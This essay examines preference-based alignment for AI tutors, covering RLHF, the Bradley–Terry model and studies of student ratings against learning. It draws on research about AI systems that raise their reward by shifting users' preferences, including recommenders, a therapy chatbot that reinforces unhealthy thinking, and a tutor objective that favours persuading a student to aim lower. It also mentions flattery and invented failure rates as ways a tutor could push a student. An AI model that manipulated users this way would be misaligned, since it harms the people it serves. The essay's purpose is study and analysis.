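# Preference-based alignment when an AI system is meant to change its user, as in education

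## Preference-based alignment and the special case of teaching

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for making an AI system behave as people want. Developers gather evidence of what people prefer, turn that evidence into a numerical score, and train the system to earn a high score. The approach suits a system meant to serve wants that a person already has. It fits less easily when the person uses the system to change, whether by learning a subject, getting over a fear or eating differently. The person's initial preferences may then be a poor guide to what the system should do.

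Maya, a hypothetical student, starts using an AI tutor in September and has a maths exam in June. She wants to pass, but mathematics itself doesn't interest her. She dislikes exercises and asks the tutor for finished solutions. A tutor that gives her what she asks for will please her on most evenings, but it may leave her unable to solve a problem on her own in the exam.

### From comparisons to a trained system

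The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements of its responses and use them to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses score highly.

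Preference judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies also collect scores from one to five, or a thumbs up or down. These are all stated preferences, which are what people say they want through requests, ratings or comparisons. A revealed preference is what someone's choices suggest they want, as when a student skips a hint to get to the answer.

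A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects choices to numbers. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring text about a 73% chance, and a three-point gap about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and the scores have no meaning beyond that. The model scores a piece of text and has no input for how the text affected the reader a month later.

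Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed how well this can work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of GPT-3, the company's language model at the time. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The contractors then preferred the output of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team claimed only to have matched the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its contractors and researchers. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which Lambert says also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

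So the preferences of people Maya has never met probably shaped how her tutor's underlying model responds. A developer can add her own preferences, and *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a tutor that does this. It has six teaching styles, including a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a concise cheat-sheet. For each question it displays answers in two styles, the student picks one, and the program updates its estimate of that student's tastes, starting from what earlier students chose. The paper measures regret, the amount by which the two displayed answers fall short of the student's favourite. On students and topics held back from development, the method removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable regret that comes from choosing styles at random.

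Those students were simulated by language models. Puech and colleagues also measured the students' preferences, not their learning, and they caution that the style students prefer may not be the one that best supports learning. With Maya, the program might well settle on the cheat-sheet, which would be the right choice if judged only by her preference.

### The assumption that preferences stay put

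That design treats a student's preferences as a hidden set of numbers that stays the same through a session of 24 questions, which is a modest assumption over a single session. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find that existing methods across the field make a much stronger assumption, representing what a person wants by one unchanging reward function. This function gives each action or outcome a number, and the system tries to make the total as large as possible. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the same criticism and add that researchers treat preferences as "external to the system". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls this the "stationarity assumption" and points out that personalised assistants make it too, since they take their current estimate of the user's preferences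 as the target. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), applied work also often relies on feedback collected at one point in time.

Two assumptions here can fail separately. One is that preferences do not change, and the other is that the system does not change them. Suppose Maya makes a friend who loves geometry, and by January she shares some of that enthusiasm. The tutor's September data are then out of date, and new data will fix that. But if the tutor itself caused the change, measuring her preferences again does not settle whether it did well, because it helped produce the preferences its designers now use to judge it. Carroll and colleagues make this point about refitting a reward model at intervals, noting that a person whom the system has kept in a certain state of mind may report wanting to stay in it. Their formal model, the dynamic reward MDP, allows the reward function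 to change, including through the system's actions.

For many uses the simpler assumption does no harm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is generally critical of preference-based methods but accepts the assumption for short interactions that can be separated from their wider social setting. It also accepts a single numerical reward for narrow tasks in which people know how to trade one good against another, such as solving maths homework. That is reasonable if the homework is only a task to complete. But an engineer who needs an integral and a student who is supposed to be learning integration may type the same request, and a finished solution fully meets only the engineer's need.

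### What a tutor can change

An AI tutor can change Maya's skills, for example by teaching her to factorise a quadratic, without changing what she wants. It can change her beliefs, including beliefs about studying, such as whether reading solutions is enough. It can change her preferences over means, so that she still wants only to pass but would now rather do it by working through problems. It can also change her basic values, so that she comes to care about mathematics for its own sake.

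The formal models make these distinctions differently. Carroll and colleagues put everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, into one "cognitive state". Kanwal and Tran keep beliefs in a separate variable and sort preferences into layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Maya's distaste for tonight's exercises belongs to the first layer and her indifference to mathematics to the last. Carroll and colleagues set out to show that a training objective can reward influence nobody asked for, and a single state is enough for that. Kanwal and Tran's finer model is more useful for a tutor, because correcting Maya's mistake about how to study needs much less justification than changing what she cares about.

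These distinctions are not strict. An experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) primed people with different beliefs about what an AI agent could do, and their stated preferences shifted by a statistically significant amount. The experiment concerned software agents, not study methods, but it directly shows that a comparison can record both belief and desire. Tan and colleagues observe that when people discover what they find pleasant, what they value for its own sake may change too. If Maya gets good at algebra, she may start to like it, even if no one planned that.

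### Unwelcome effort, mistaken belief, new value

Maya clicks "show solution". The click is compatible with at least three states of mind, and a preference-based design copes with them unequally well.

In the case of unwelcome effort, Maya wants the result but dislikes the work that produces it. She knows the exercises would prepare her for her exam in June, but at nine in the evening she asks for the solution anyway. Kanwal and Tran cite a large body of psychology and economics on this pattern, in which people give immediate relief more weight than their own longer-term goals would justify. A preference-based design has most of what it needs here, because Maya already holds the preference that ought to govern and can state it. The designer can ask her about the exam instead of about the next response. The designer must still decide how much weight to give her wish not to spend every evening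 on algebra, which is also a real preference, and a log of clicks does not show how much free time she would give up for a better mark.

In the case of mistaken belief, the learner has no inner conflict. Suppose Maya thinks that reading a finished solution prepares her as well as working through the problem would, but for her, at this stage, it does not. She will choose solutions whether she is asked about tonight or about the exam, so collecting more of her preferences, however carefully, will only repeat the error. The designer has to learn which method works from a source other than the preference data, and then estimate Maya's informed preference, which is what she would want if she had the relevant facts and no mistaken beliefs, with her basic aims unchanged. Tan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution to the problem of changing preferences. It is a natural one, because people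 who revise a belief about what works usually revise their choice of means. The estimate can still be wrong, since Maya might decide on learning the truth that a lower mark will do.

In another case, the system is supposed to bring the learner to value something new. Suppose Maya's school chose the tutor in the hope that its students would come to enjoy mathematics. Maya has made no factual error that a tutor could correct, and she might still not care about the subject after learning everything about its uses and beauty. Her informed preference doesn't help, because it holds fixed the basic aims that the school hopes to change. According to Tan and colleagues, when values change through drift, choice or a transforming experience, the later preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the earlier ones. Maya would vote against the extra hours in September but might be grateful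 for them by June if she had come to enjoy mathematics, and her preferences at either date do not settle which date should count.

A preference-based design can support the tutor's goal here only if Maya has a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. She might wish that she enjoyed maths, in which case the tutor would be helping with a change she wanted. If she has no such wish, the goal must come from somewhere else, such as role norms, the standards of good conduct that apply to a teacher whatever the student wants.

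This ordering reflects what is missing from the preference data, not how hard the teaching is. Getting a tired student to do exercises she already believes are worthwhile may well be harder than correcting a false belief about them.

The same cases arise with other systems. Carroll and colleagues describe a health assistant whose user, Alice, asks it to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. This is a case of unwelcome effort, but one that Alice anticipated. The researchers also describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The developers fit a reward model to Charlie's preferences at that point and train the chatbot to score well on it over long conversations, so it will probably encourage those patterns, even if he would inevitably have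 questioned them later. Whether Charlie has a mistaken belief or needs a new value depends on what underlies the patterns, and a human therapist might need several sessions to find out.

### Change as a side effect and change as the purpose

Much of the research on AI systems that alter preferences began with a different concern: recommenders, the programs that choose the next video or post. Carroll and colleagues explain that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, which reflects the user's tastes at the time. It can therefore increase its total reward by moving the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody at the company wanted the user to change. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering the feed shifted the emotions that people expressed in their own posts.

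The designer of a recommender can plausibly treat no influence as the safe setting and try to get closer to it. The usual baseline is the inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. But a tutor has failed if its student ends up exactly as she would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues recognize this. They list both teaching a complex concept and manipulating preferences as examples of influence that takes time, and they allow that beneficial influence may be "the main value proposition" of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Kanwal and Tran go further, pointing to a long precedent for deliberately shaping preferences, from moral education to public health campaigns against smoking.

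An educational purpose does not excuse every effect a system has on its user. A tutor built to teach algebra may, as a side effect, leave a student unable to start a problem without a hint, and that deserves as much suspicion as anything a recommender system does. But the developer can write down an intended change in advance, which gives other people a chance to object to it.

Some developers already specify a training target other than the learner's own preferences. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses the term "pedagogical alignment" for training a model towards guided problem-solving, targeted feedback and support that adapts to the student. It notes that the developers of LearnLM, a tutoring model, used RLHF to make the model follow teaching instructions more closely. This approach uses the same comparisons and reward models as before, but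 with a different standard for which response is better.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists what people have proposed that AI systems in general should aim to follow or serve: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. It warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people have scaled them back to fit their circumstances. The choice of aim affects how the system would help Maya. Following her instructions would mean giving her a finished solution, following her informed preference would probably mean giving her exercises, and serving her interests might mean giving her something she has never thought of asking for.

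Another question is which methods the system may use to change its user. Suppose everyone, including Maya, agreed that she should do the exercises. The tutor could explain why they help, or refuse to show solutions until she has tried. It could also flatter her, or frighten her with invented failure rates. Any of these might get her to do the exercises.

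## What learners' ratings, requests and choices say about their learning

Suppose the developer of Maya's tutor trains it on students' choices. A student who gets stuck sees two replies, a full solution and a hint, and picks the one she prefers. Over thousands of these comparisons, students pick the solution 70% of the time. After training, the tutor will usually give solutions more than 70% of the time.

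### How a 70% preference becomes a 97% habit

The Bradley–Terry model converts the 70% into a gap between two scores. If r(S) is the score of the solution and r(H) the score of the hint, then

r(S) − r(H) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The developer now adjusts the tutor so that its replies score highly. If only the score counted, the tutor would give the solution every time, because the solution always scores higher. Developers normally penalize the model for moving away from the original model, partly because a reward model is reliable only for text like its training text. The usual penalty is a number b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A larger b makes the penalty stronger.

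The balance between score and penalty has an exact solution. Moving probability from hints to solutions gains 0.85 per unit moved, however much has already moved. The cost per unit rises as the tutor gets further from where it began, and equals b times the change so far in the logarithm of the odds. Gain and cost are equal when the log-odds have shifted by 0.85/b, which means that

new odds of a solution = old odds × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/b).

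At b = 0.25 the exponent is 4, and the odds of the tutor giving a solution rather than a hint grow about thirtyfold. If it started out giving each half the time, it ends up giving solutions about 97% of the time.

| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | Solutions, if the tutor began at 50% | Solutions, if the tutor began at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 58% |
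| 0.25 | 30 | 97% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The tutor matches the students' 70% only when b = 1 and it starts from an even split. Weaker penalties exaggerate even a small majority. At b = 0.25, a 55% preference for solutions moves the tutor from an even split to giving solutions 69% of the time. Starting with a tutor that gives more hints than solutions helps less than one might hope, as the last column shows.

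Real training stops short of the exact optimum, and solutions and hints come in many kinds with different scores. A good reward model might also score hints higher when a student writes "let me try first", since such students tend to prefer them. But if nothing in the conversation separates the students, a single score can't distinguish two cases. Every student might want the solution seven times in ten, or seven students in ten might always want it and three never. Both cases produce the same 0.85, and in the second, the three students who never want solutions get them 97% of the time.

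To restore the even split, a developer would have to add 0.85 to the hint's score. The comparisons don't justify that change, so the developer would need evidence that students who get hints learn more.

### What a rating of a hint measures

Students can rate a hint after using it, so ratings might seem a better source of evidence than choices. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two field trials in an introductory Python course, part of an online master's degree at the University of Michigan. Students stuck on an assignment could click for a hint written by GPT-4 and then mark it helpful or unhelpful. The researchers varied whether and how the system also prompted students to reflect on their problem in writing.

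In one trial, 33 students completed at least one exchange with the system. Some saw the reflection question before the hint, some after it, and some not at all. Those who saw it before the hint answered it more often and in more detail. They marked 54% of their hints helpful, compared with 61% in the group that never saw the question, but the sample was small and the difference was not significant (p = 0.80). In the other trial, 64 students completed an exchange, and all of them saw the question before the hint. One group only had to suggest what the bug might be, while the other also had to explain its effect and propose a fix. The second group proposed fixes more often (p = 0.002) and gave their hints lower ratings (p = 0.017). In both trials, the groups did not differ significantly in how often their next submission solved the problem.

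This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 381 rated hints in the larger trial came from 64 students, and the significance test appears to treat each rating as independent, so a few students who gave many low ratings could account for much of the gap. The researchers also didn't test what students could do later without hints. The trials give some reason to think that students rate help lower when they have to think more before getting it, but they don't show that the lower-rated version taught more.

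Even the modest reading is a problem for preference-based training. Students were rating the hint, but their ratings seem to have depended on how much work they had to do to get it. A reward model fitted to those ratings would give a higher score to a tutor that asked students to do less work. Choi and colleagues connect this directly to RLHF and argue that learners often prefer what is convenient to what teaches them.

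*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared lectures with classes in which university physics students worked through problems themselves. Students in the active classes scored higher on a test of the material but felt they had learned less. They seem to have taken the effort as a sign that the lesson was going badly.

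*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI tutors several explanations that psychologists have given for errors like this. People tend to mistake the ease of following an explanation for understanding it, and they choose comfortable study methods over effective ones. The weakest performers can also be the worst judges of their own performance. In an experiment by Kruger and Dunning, people in the bottom quarter put themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile. Kobler and colleagues therefore expect a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which the features that raise a tutor's ratings lower its educational value.

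Their own check only partly supports the claim. They took 100 conversations from a set in which students of English had rated ChatGPT's responses, and compared the ratings with measures of the students' behaviour. Satisfaction was almost uncorrelated with whether a student explored ideas or sought answers (r = −0.02), and not significantly correlated with any of the other measures. A sample of that size could easily miss a weak relationship in either direction. More importantly, a lack of correlation has different consequences for training than an inverse relationship. If the relationship is inverse, training harder on ratings reliably makes the tutor worse. If ratings are unrelated to good study habits, training on them may make the tutor's teaching better or worse, depending on what else the ratings reflect.

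### Practice with the tool and exams without it

To find out which of these happens, researchers have to give students an exam without the tool. Bastani and colleagues did this in high school mathematics (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, and others with a version instructed to encourage their own work and not simply give answers. According to the summary in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), unguided access harmed performance on the later exam, and the harm disappeared with the guarded version. Both groups used the same underlying model, so access to GPT-4 alone can't explain the difference.

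A similar experiment with college students also recorded what the students thought. In *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, Li, Liu and Ye (2026) gave each participant one of three tools for a practice session: a search engine, standard ChatGPT, or ChatGPT instructed to guide students towards discovering the answer. On a paper exam afterwards, the standard ChatGPT group scored 4.18% lower than the search group, and the guided group scored 9.23% higher. The researchers attribute the guided group's result to longer practice, more rounds of conversation and more critical engagement.

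Learners' reactions would have misled a developer. Students were 3.8 times more likely to use standard ChatGPT than the search engine, and they overestimated how much it helped them learn. They recognised the advantages of the guided version but still relied more on the standard one. Each student had only one tool, so this last finding compares different groups and doesn't show that anyone chose the standard version over the guided one. *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the study, reports that students also scored about seven points higher during practice with standard ChatGPT than with the search engine. If so, practice scores would have ranked those two tools in the opposite order from the exam.

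However, standard ChatGPT lowered scores only on questions where students selected an answer from a list. It had a positive effect on questions where they had to construct their own answer, so even this experiment does not show that ChatGPT harms learning in general.

Its exam also came soon after practice, and some losses may take longer to show. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese school students over 30 months, comparing students who took up generative AI at different times. AI use raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%. Within six months, monthly closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. Scores on the high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and those losses took about two years to appear in full. The study was not randomised, and students who adopted AI early may also have been changing in other ways.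 But we would expect this pattern if students used AI to do the work that homework was meant to make them do.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, found a related split in American placement test scores, according to the education think tank FutureEd. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of certain word problems that students answered correctly under supervision fell from about 80% to about 60%, while their unsupervised scores on word problems rose. Scores on graphing problems did not fall, which makes a general decline in mathematics a less likely explanation.

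If Maya's tutor were trained on her homework marks, her completion times or how often she came back, it would still be rewarded for giving her solutions. All of these measures can improve as her chances in June get worse. Adding them to her ratings would give the developer more data, but much of it would also favor giving her solutions.

### A restriction that did not help

Fischer and colleagues tested whether delaying access to an AI tutor would help students learn, and got a result they hadn't predicted. They recruited university students in Berlin to study an economics text for 25 minutes before a test, and analysed data from 334 of them. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third could open the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. Before collecting data, the researchers registered their prediction that the third group would do best, because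 the delay would stop students from replacing reading with chat.

Students with the tutor throughout outscored the text-only group by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group past about 13% of it. The delayed group outscored the text-only group by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The 0.21 gap between the two tutor groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066), so the trial gives suggestive evidence that the delay did harm. It gives fairly good evidence that students used free access sensibly. Those with the tutor throughout read for almost six minutes before asking anything, and asked more as they went on. The delayed students sent a burst of questions as soon as they could.

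The researchers also asked everyone how long a person should read before turning to the tutor to do well. Average answers ranged from about 15 to 17 minutes, an even longer delay than the one that seems to have held students back. In this case, what students chose when left alone (their revealed preference) worked better than both what they recommended and what the researchers' own theory of good teaching prescribed.

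Enjoyment is harder to interpret. Only the delayed group enjoyed preparing significantly more than the text-only group did, though its test scores were not significantly higher. The trial doesn't establish that the more enjoyable version of the tutor taught less, because enjoyment did not differ significantly between the two tutor groups.

Revealed preference is also a better guide to learning in a laboratory than in ordinary study. Students in the trial could not finish early, had no homework for the tutor to do, and earned 25 cents for each correct test answer, so they had little to gain by using the tutor as a substitute for study. But Maya, working at nine in the evening with a set of exercises due, can save an hour by having the tutor do them. The trial also found gains mostly among students who said they rarely put off important work, although the researchers call those subgroup results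 only suggestive.

### What students do when a tutor offers guidance

Outside the laboratory, students often ask for answers. Kobler and colleagues analysed 12,650 messages in 500 conversations from university courses. Four of their five data sets came from optional tools that instructors had built to guide students with questions or structured practice. The fifth, StudyChat, came from a computing course that encouraged students to use an ordinary AI assistant for all their coursework. A language model classified each exchange. With the guiding tools, students mainly sought answers in 66.5% of conversations and explored the material in 15.5%. In StudyChat, the figures were 92% and 2%.

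The paper also reports that students ignored guidance 49% of the time, reworded their question to get around it 20.8% of the time, and asked outright for the answer 18.3% of the time. These are unlikely to be shares of every offer of guidance. The paper's resistance score counts an outright refusal as 1 and an ignored offer as a half, so those shares alone would give a score above 0.4, but the reported scores average about 0.22. The percentages may describe only exchanges in which students avoided guidance, or the averaging across conversations may explain the gap. Either way, they don't show that students resist guidance nearly nine times in ten.

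Its account of copied homework also needs care. The abstract says that students paste in assignment questions word for word when the tool is built into a course. Yet the human raters saw no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they judged. The automated measure was especially poor on a tool for practising past exam questions, where it flagged 72% of conversations and the human raters flagged only 7%. A student who asks that tool for another exam question and then for the answer is using it as its designers intended.

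Timing strongly affected students' requests. Students in one biochemistry course did 59.7% of their semester's chatting with a tutor called DrNucleicAlice in a single exam week. Across the optional tools, students' messages got shorter and more urgent around assessments. A reward model trained on DrNucleicAlice's logs would learn mainly what students want in the week of an exam, and the tutor would follow those preferences even in weeks without one. This sampling problem is separate from any mistakes students make about learning, and a developer can reduce it by weighting each week equally.

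Students may also resist more when the tutor is stricter. Earlier in the same course, they had used DrMattTabolism, which asked guiding questions but gave in when pressed. DrNucleicAlice kept asking questions until a student showed understanding, and resistance to it was about twice as high (0.33 against 0.16). But students used DrNucleicAlice later in the semester, when they were busier and more tired, so the comparison can't separate the effect of strictness from the effect of timing.

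A larger collection of chats suggests that developers often test their tutors on unrealistically cooperative students. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,490 chats from nine data sets. Scaffolding is the practice of giving a learner just enough support to manage the next step and withdrawing it as she improves. A language model scored each turn for how much scaffolding the tutor gave and for uptake, how far the student went along with it, from −1 to +1. In four sets built to develop and test tutors, average uptake ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, and some of the students were language models.

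Average uptake was 0.36 for an English writing tutor and 0.30 for a science and engineering tutor, both of which guided real university students. It was close to zero for two chatbots that were not instructed to guide. A Khan Academy data set scored higher, at 0.68, but it consists of selected examples of effective use. Two people reviewed a sample of the uptake scores and agreed with about 79% of them, so the broad contrast between test data and real use is more reliable than any single score.

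Students can get around a chatbot's questions by asking again more bluntly, and Neagu and colleagues point out that doing so has almost no social consequences. Maya might hesitate to tell a human tutor three times to stop asking questions and give her the answer. With a chatbot, nobody is there to think her rude or slow, and the chatbot has no authority to insist. Her requests to it may therefore be more candid than those she would make to a teacher, but she also lacks the small social pressure that might have got her to try the next step.

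### When a student has good reason to skip the hint

A student who skips a hint doesn't always lose a chance to learn. Neagu and colleagues argue that students often bypass guidance because it doesn't match what they are trying to do. Education researchers distinguish instrumental help-seeking, in which a student asks for just enough help to continue, from executive help-seeking, in which she hands the task over. A blunt request can be either kind, and a student who has worked on a problem for two hours and is missing one fact may learn more from being told it than from another leading question.

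In an example from Neagu and colleagues, a tutor asked a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student asked whether another method they already knew would work instead. The scoring system gave this reply −0.5 for uptake because the student had departed from the tutor's approach. In another chat, a student who received a complete worked solution replied with their own working, perhaps to check it, and scored −1. Both students were doing mathematics, but training a tutor to maximise uptake would penalise it for conversations like these.

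Their argument makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a student can skip the tutor's guidance and learn just as well by another route. This is a factual claim that an exam can settle for a given group of students. Neagu and colleagues didn't measure learning outcomes, so they show only that bypassing the guidance could be harmless, not how often it is. The Berlin trial gives the claim some indirect support, since students did well when they could decide when to ask for help. But in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Bastani and colleagues, the version that held back answers led to better exam results, which counts against assuming the claim holds in general.

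The other claim is that students have aims besides learning. Maya may ask for a solution because she has a history essay to finish and cares more about history. An exam might show that she learned less algebra that evening, but not that she chose badly, because the developer's evidence about learning can't settle how much algebra she ought to want. Calling her request a mistake would treat a trade-off she is entitled to make as a false belief about how people learn.

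Neagu and colleagues recommend giving the tutor more of the context outside the chat, such as earlier attempts and time already spent on the task. That would help the tutor tell a student who has been stuck for hours from one who hasn't started. It would help less in telling Maya's interest in history from simple reluctance, and the tutor would probably have to ask her.

### Satisfaction without a loss of learning

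Students can like a tutor without learning less from it. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) reports an eight-week study of 76 students of English at an Italian technical school. Half did their usual homework on a website, and the other half did the same exercises in conversation with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as a tutor. The students with GPT-4 rated their homework as more interesting and felt better supplied with resources. Of the 35 who answered whether they wanted to keep the tutor, 32 said yes, and the three who said no were all in their last year of school.

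Over the whole sample, the GPT-4 group's test scores rose slightly more, by 0.25 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant. Third-years in the GPT-4 group gained 0.60 standard deviations more than their classmates, while fifth-years showed no difference. The third-year result is fragile because the researchers tested only for an improvement (p = 0.044), and a test that also allowed for harm would roughly double that p-value. With 76 students, the trial also can't rule out a small overall loss. It is still evidence against the idea that if students enjoy a tutor, it must be letting them avoid work.

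Kobler and colleagues object that when the analysis included both how much students typed and whether they were in the GPT-4 group, only the amount typed predicted learning gains. They add that a word count can't distinguish real discussion from repeated attempts to get the answer. The point about word counts is fair. The other objection is weaker, because the tutor led students in the GPT-4 group to type more. If a tutor helps by getting students to write more English, controlling for the amount they write will make the tutor appear to have no effect.

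AI that spares students some work can also help them learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gains were concentrated among middle-performing students. The benefit was still present a week later. The researchers attribute part of it to students spending less time writing and more time seeking information.

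The trials differ in subject, age group and software, so any explanation of their mixed results is tentative. One that fits most of them is that the results depend on how the tool changes the learner's effort. The Italian tutor replaced homework that came with little feedback, and students wrote about twice as much with the tutor. Contractor and Reyes's students saved effort on writing and spent some of it finding things out. In both cases, students did more of the activity that teaches. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, standard ChatGPT could do the step that the exam later tested. The more demanding reflection questions added work, which may have made students like the hint less.

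### When to trust a rating

A developer can trust learners' ratings of what they can observe. Maya knows if an explanation confused her, if the tutor repeated itself, or if it answered a different question from the one she asked. In the hint trials, for example, students wrote in their reflections that some hints missed the problem they were worried about or repeated an earlier hint. The researchers didn't need an exam to justify their response, which was to feed the students' reflections into the system that wrote the hints.

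Ratings are also reasonable evidence when two versions of a tutor ask for the same work, because neither can easily get a better rating by doing the learner's exercises. If both wait for Maya to attempt a problem before giving her a hint, her preference for one wording probably reflects clarity or tone. It might still reflect flattery, so a developer would want to check occasionally.

Learners' choices between versions of a response become hard to interpret when the versions differ in how much they leave the learner to do. The clearest example is a choice between a full solution and a hint. Developers would very much like students to make this comparison, since students provide the data for free. But their choices reflect how tired they are and what else they have to do, as well as what they believe about learning.

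Asking later can help if the learner has since found out more about her progress. Maya could rate the tutor after sitting a practice exam without it, but she would need to see her marks first. In the Berlin trial, students estimated their scores straight after the test, before seeing the results. The two tutor groups were about equally confident even though only one had clearly gained, so sitting the test was evidently not enough to show students how much the tutor had helped.

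The most direct safeguard is to check ratings against learning for each kind of change. A developer considering giving out solutions more freely can assign students at random to the old policy or the new one, collect their ratings as usual, and give everyone the same test without the tutor some weeks later. If the policy with the higher ratings also produces the higher scores, ratings can guide further small changes of that kind. The result won't carry over to a change that removes a different part of the students' work, and the Chinese exam data suggest that a few weeks may be too short a wait.

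Even then, the test score isn't the right objective by itself. If withholding solutions raised marks by five points but added three hours of homework a week, Maya might not think the extra marks were worth the time.

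## Which of a learner's changing preferences an objective counts

Whether extra marks are worth three more hours of homework a week depends partly on Maya's preferences, which may change. She is bored in September, but she may come to enjoy the subject, or the tutor may talk her into settling for a bare pass. Any training objective determines which of these preferences count, even if the developer never thinks about it.

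### Scores that depend on a state of mind

Carroll and colleagues designed the dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) to make this decision explicit. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next situation, and a single reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states that the person can be in, each with its own reward function. The rule now gives probabilities for both the next situation and the next cognitive state, and both can depend on the system's actions. So Maya can score the same lesson differently in different states, and the tutor's actions can move her between states.

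A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under the paper's definition, a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through, compared with the inaction policy. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences her. These definitions are broader than most earlier ones because they include accidental side effects, but they exclude some changes to a learner's abilities. If a tutor leaves Maya unable to factorise a quadratic but she would still score every lesson as she did before, the tutor has not influenced her in this sense, because her lost skill is part of the situation in the model, not part of her cognitive state.

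Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. An objective then has to favour some of these reward functions over others.

### Three Mayas and five lessons

Suppose the tutor has five lessons with Maya. In each, it can give her answers, make her practise, try to persuade her to aim for a lower mark, or do nothing. Maya starts as a novice. A practice lesson makes her engaged, a lesson of persuasion makes her complacent, and the other two options leave her as she was. These hypothetical scores show what she would think of each kind of lesson in each state:

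| Lesson | Novice Maya | Engaged Maya | Complacent Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Practice | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Persuasion to aim lower | −3 | −5 | +6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because Maya's choice of lessons depends on which preferences she has. As a novice, she would choose five lessons of answers. If she became engaged, she would choose five lessons of practice, and if she became complacent, she would choose five lessons of persuasion.

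Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for cases like this. Here r(θ, a) is the score Maya gives action a when she is in state θ. (In the full model, the score can also depend on the situation before and after the action.) The lessons are numbered t = 0, 1, …, n − 1. Her state is θₜ at the start of lesson t and θₙ after the last lesson. The sums run over all the lessons, and where outcomes depend on chance, each objective uses the average result.

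| Objective | What the tutor maximises | Plan for Maya | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, aₜ) | Persuasion | 21 |
| Final | Σ r(θₙ, aₜ) | Persuasion | 30 |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, aₜ) | Answers | 10 |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × r(θ, aₜ) | Answers | 10 |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, aₜ), using only policies that give her states the same probabilities as inaction | Answers | 10 |
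| Myopic | r(θₜ, aₜ), one lesson at a time | Answers | 2 per lesson |
| Privileged | Σ r(θᵖ, aₜ), for a state θᵖ that the designer names | Practice, if the designer names the engaged Maya | 20 |
| ParetoUD | No single total: every version of Maya must do at least as well as under inaction, and no other such plan may be better for one version and worse for none | Three answers and two practices, or four answers and one practice | None |

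The real-time objective scores each lesson by the preferences Maya has when it begins. Persuasion loses 3 points in the first lesson, while she is still a novice, and gains 6 in each of the other four, for a total of 21. Practice also loses 3 in the first lesson, then gains 4 in each of the others, for a total of 13. Answers score a total of 10.

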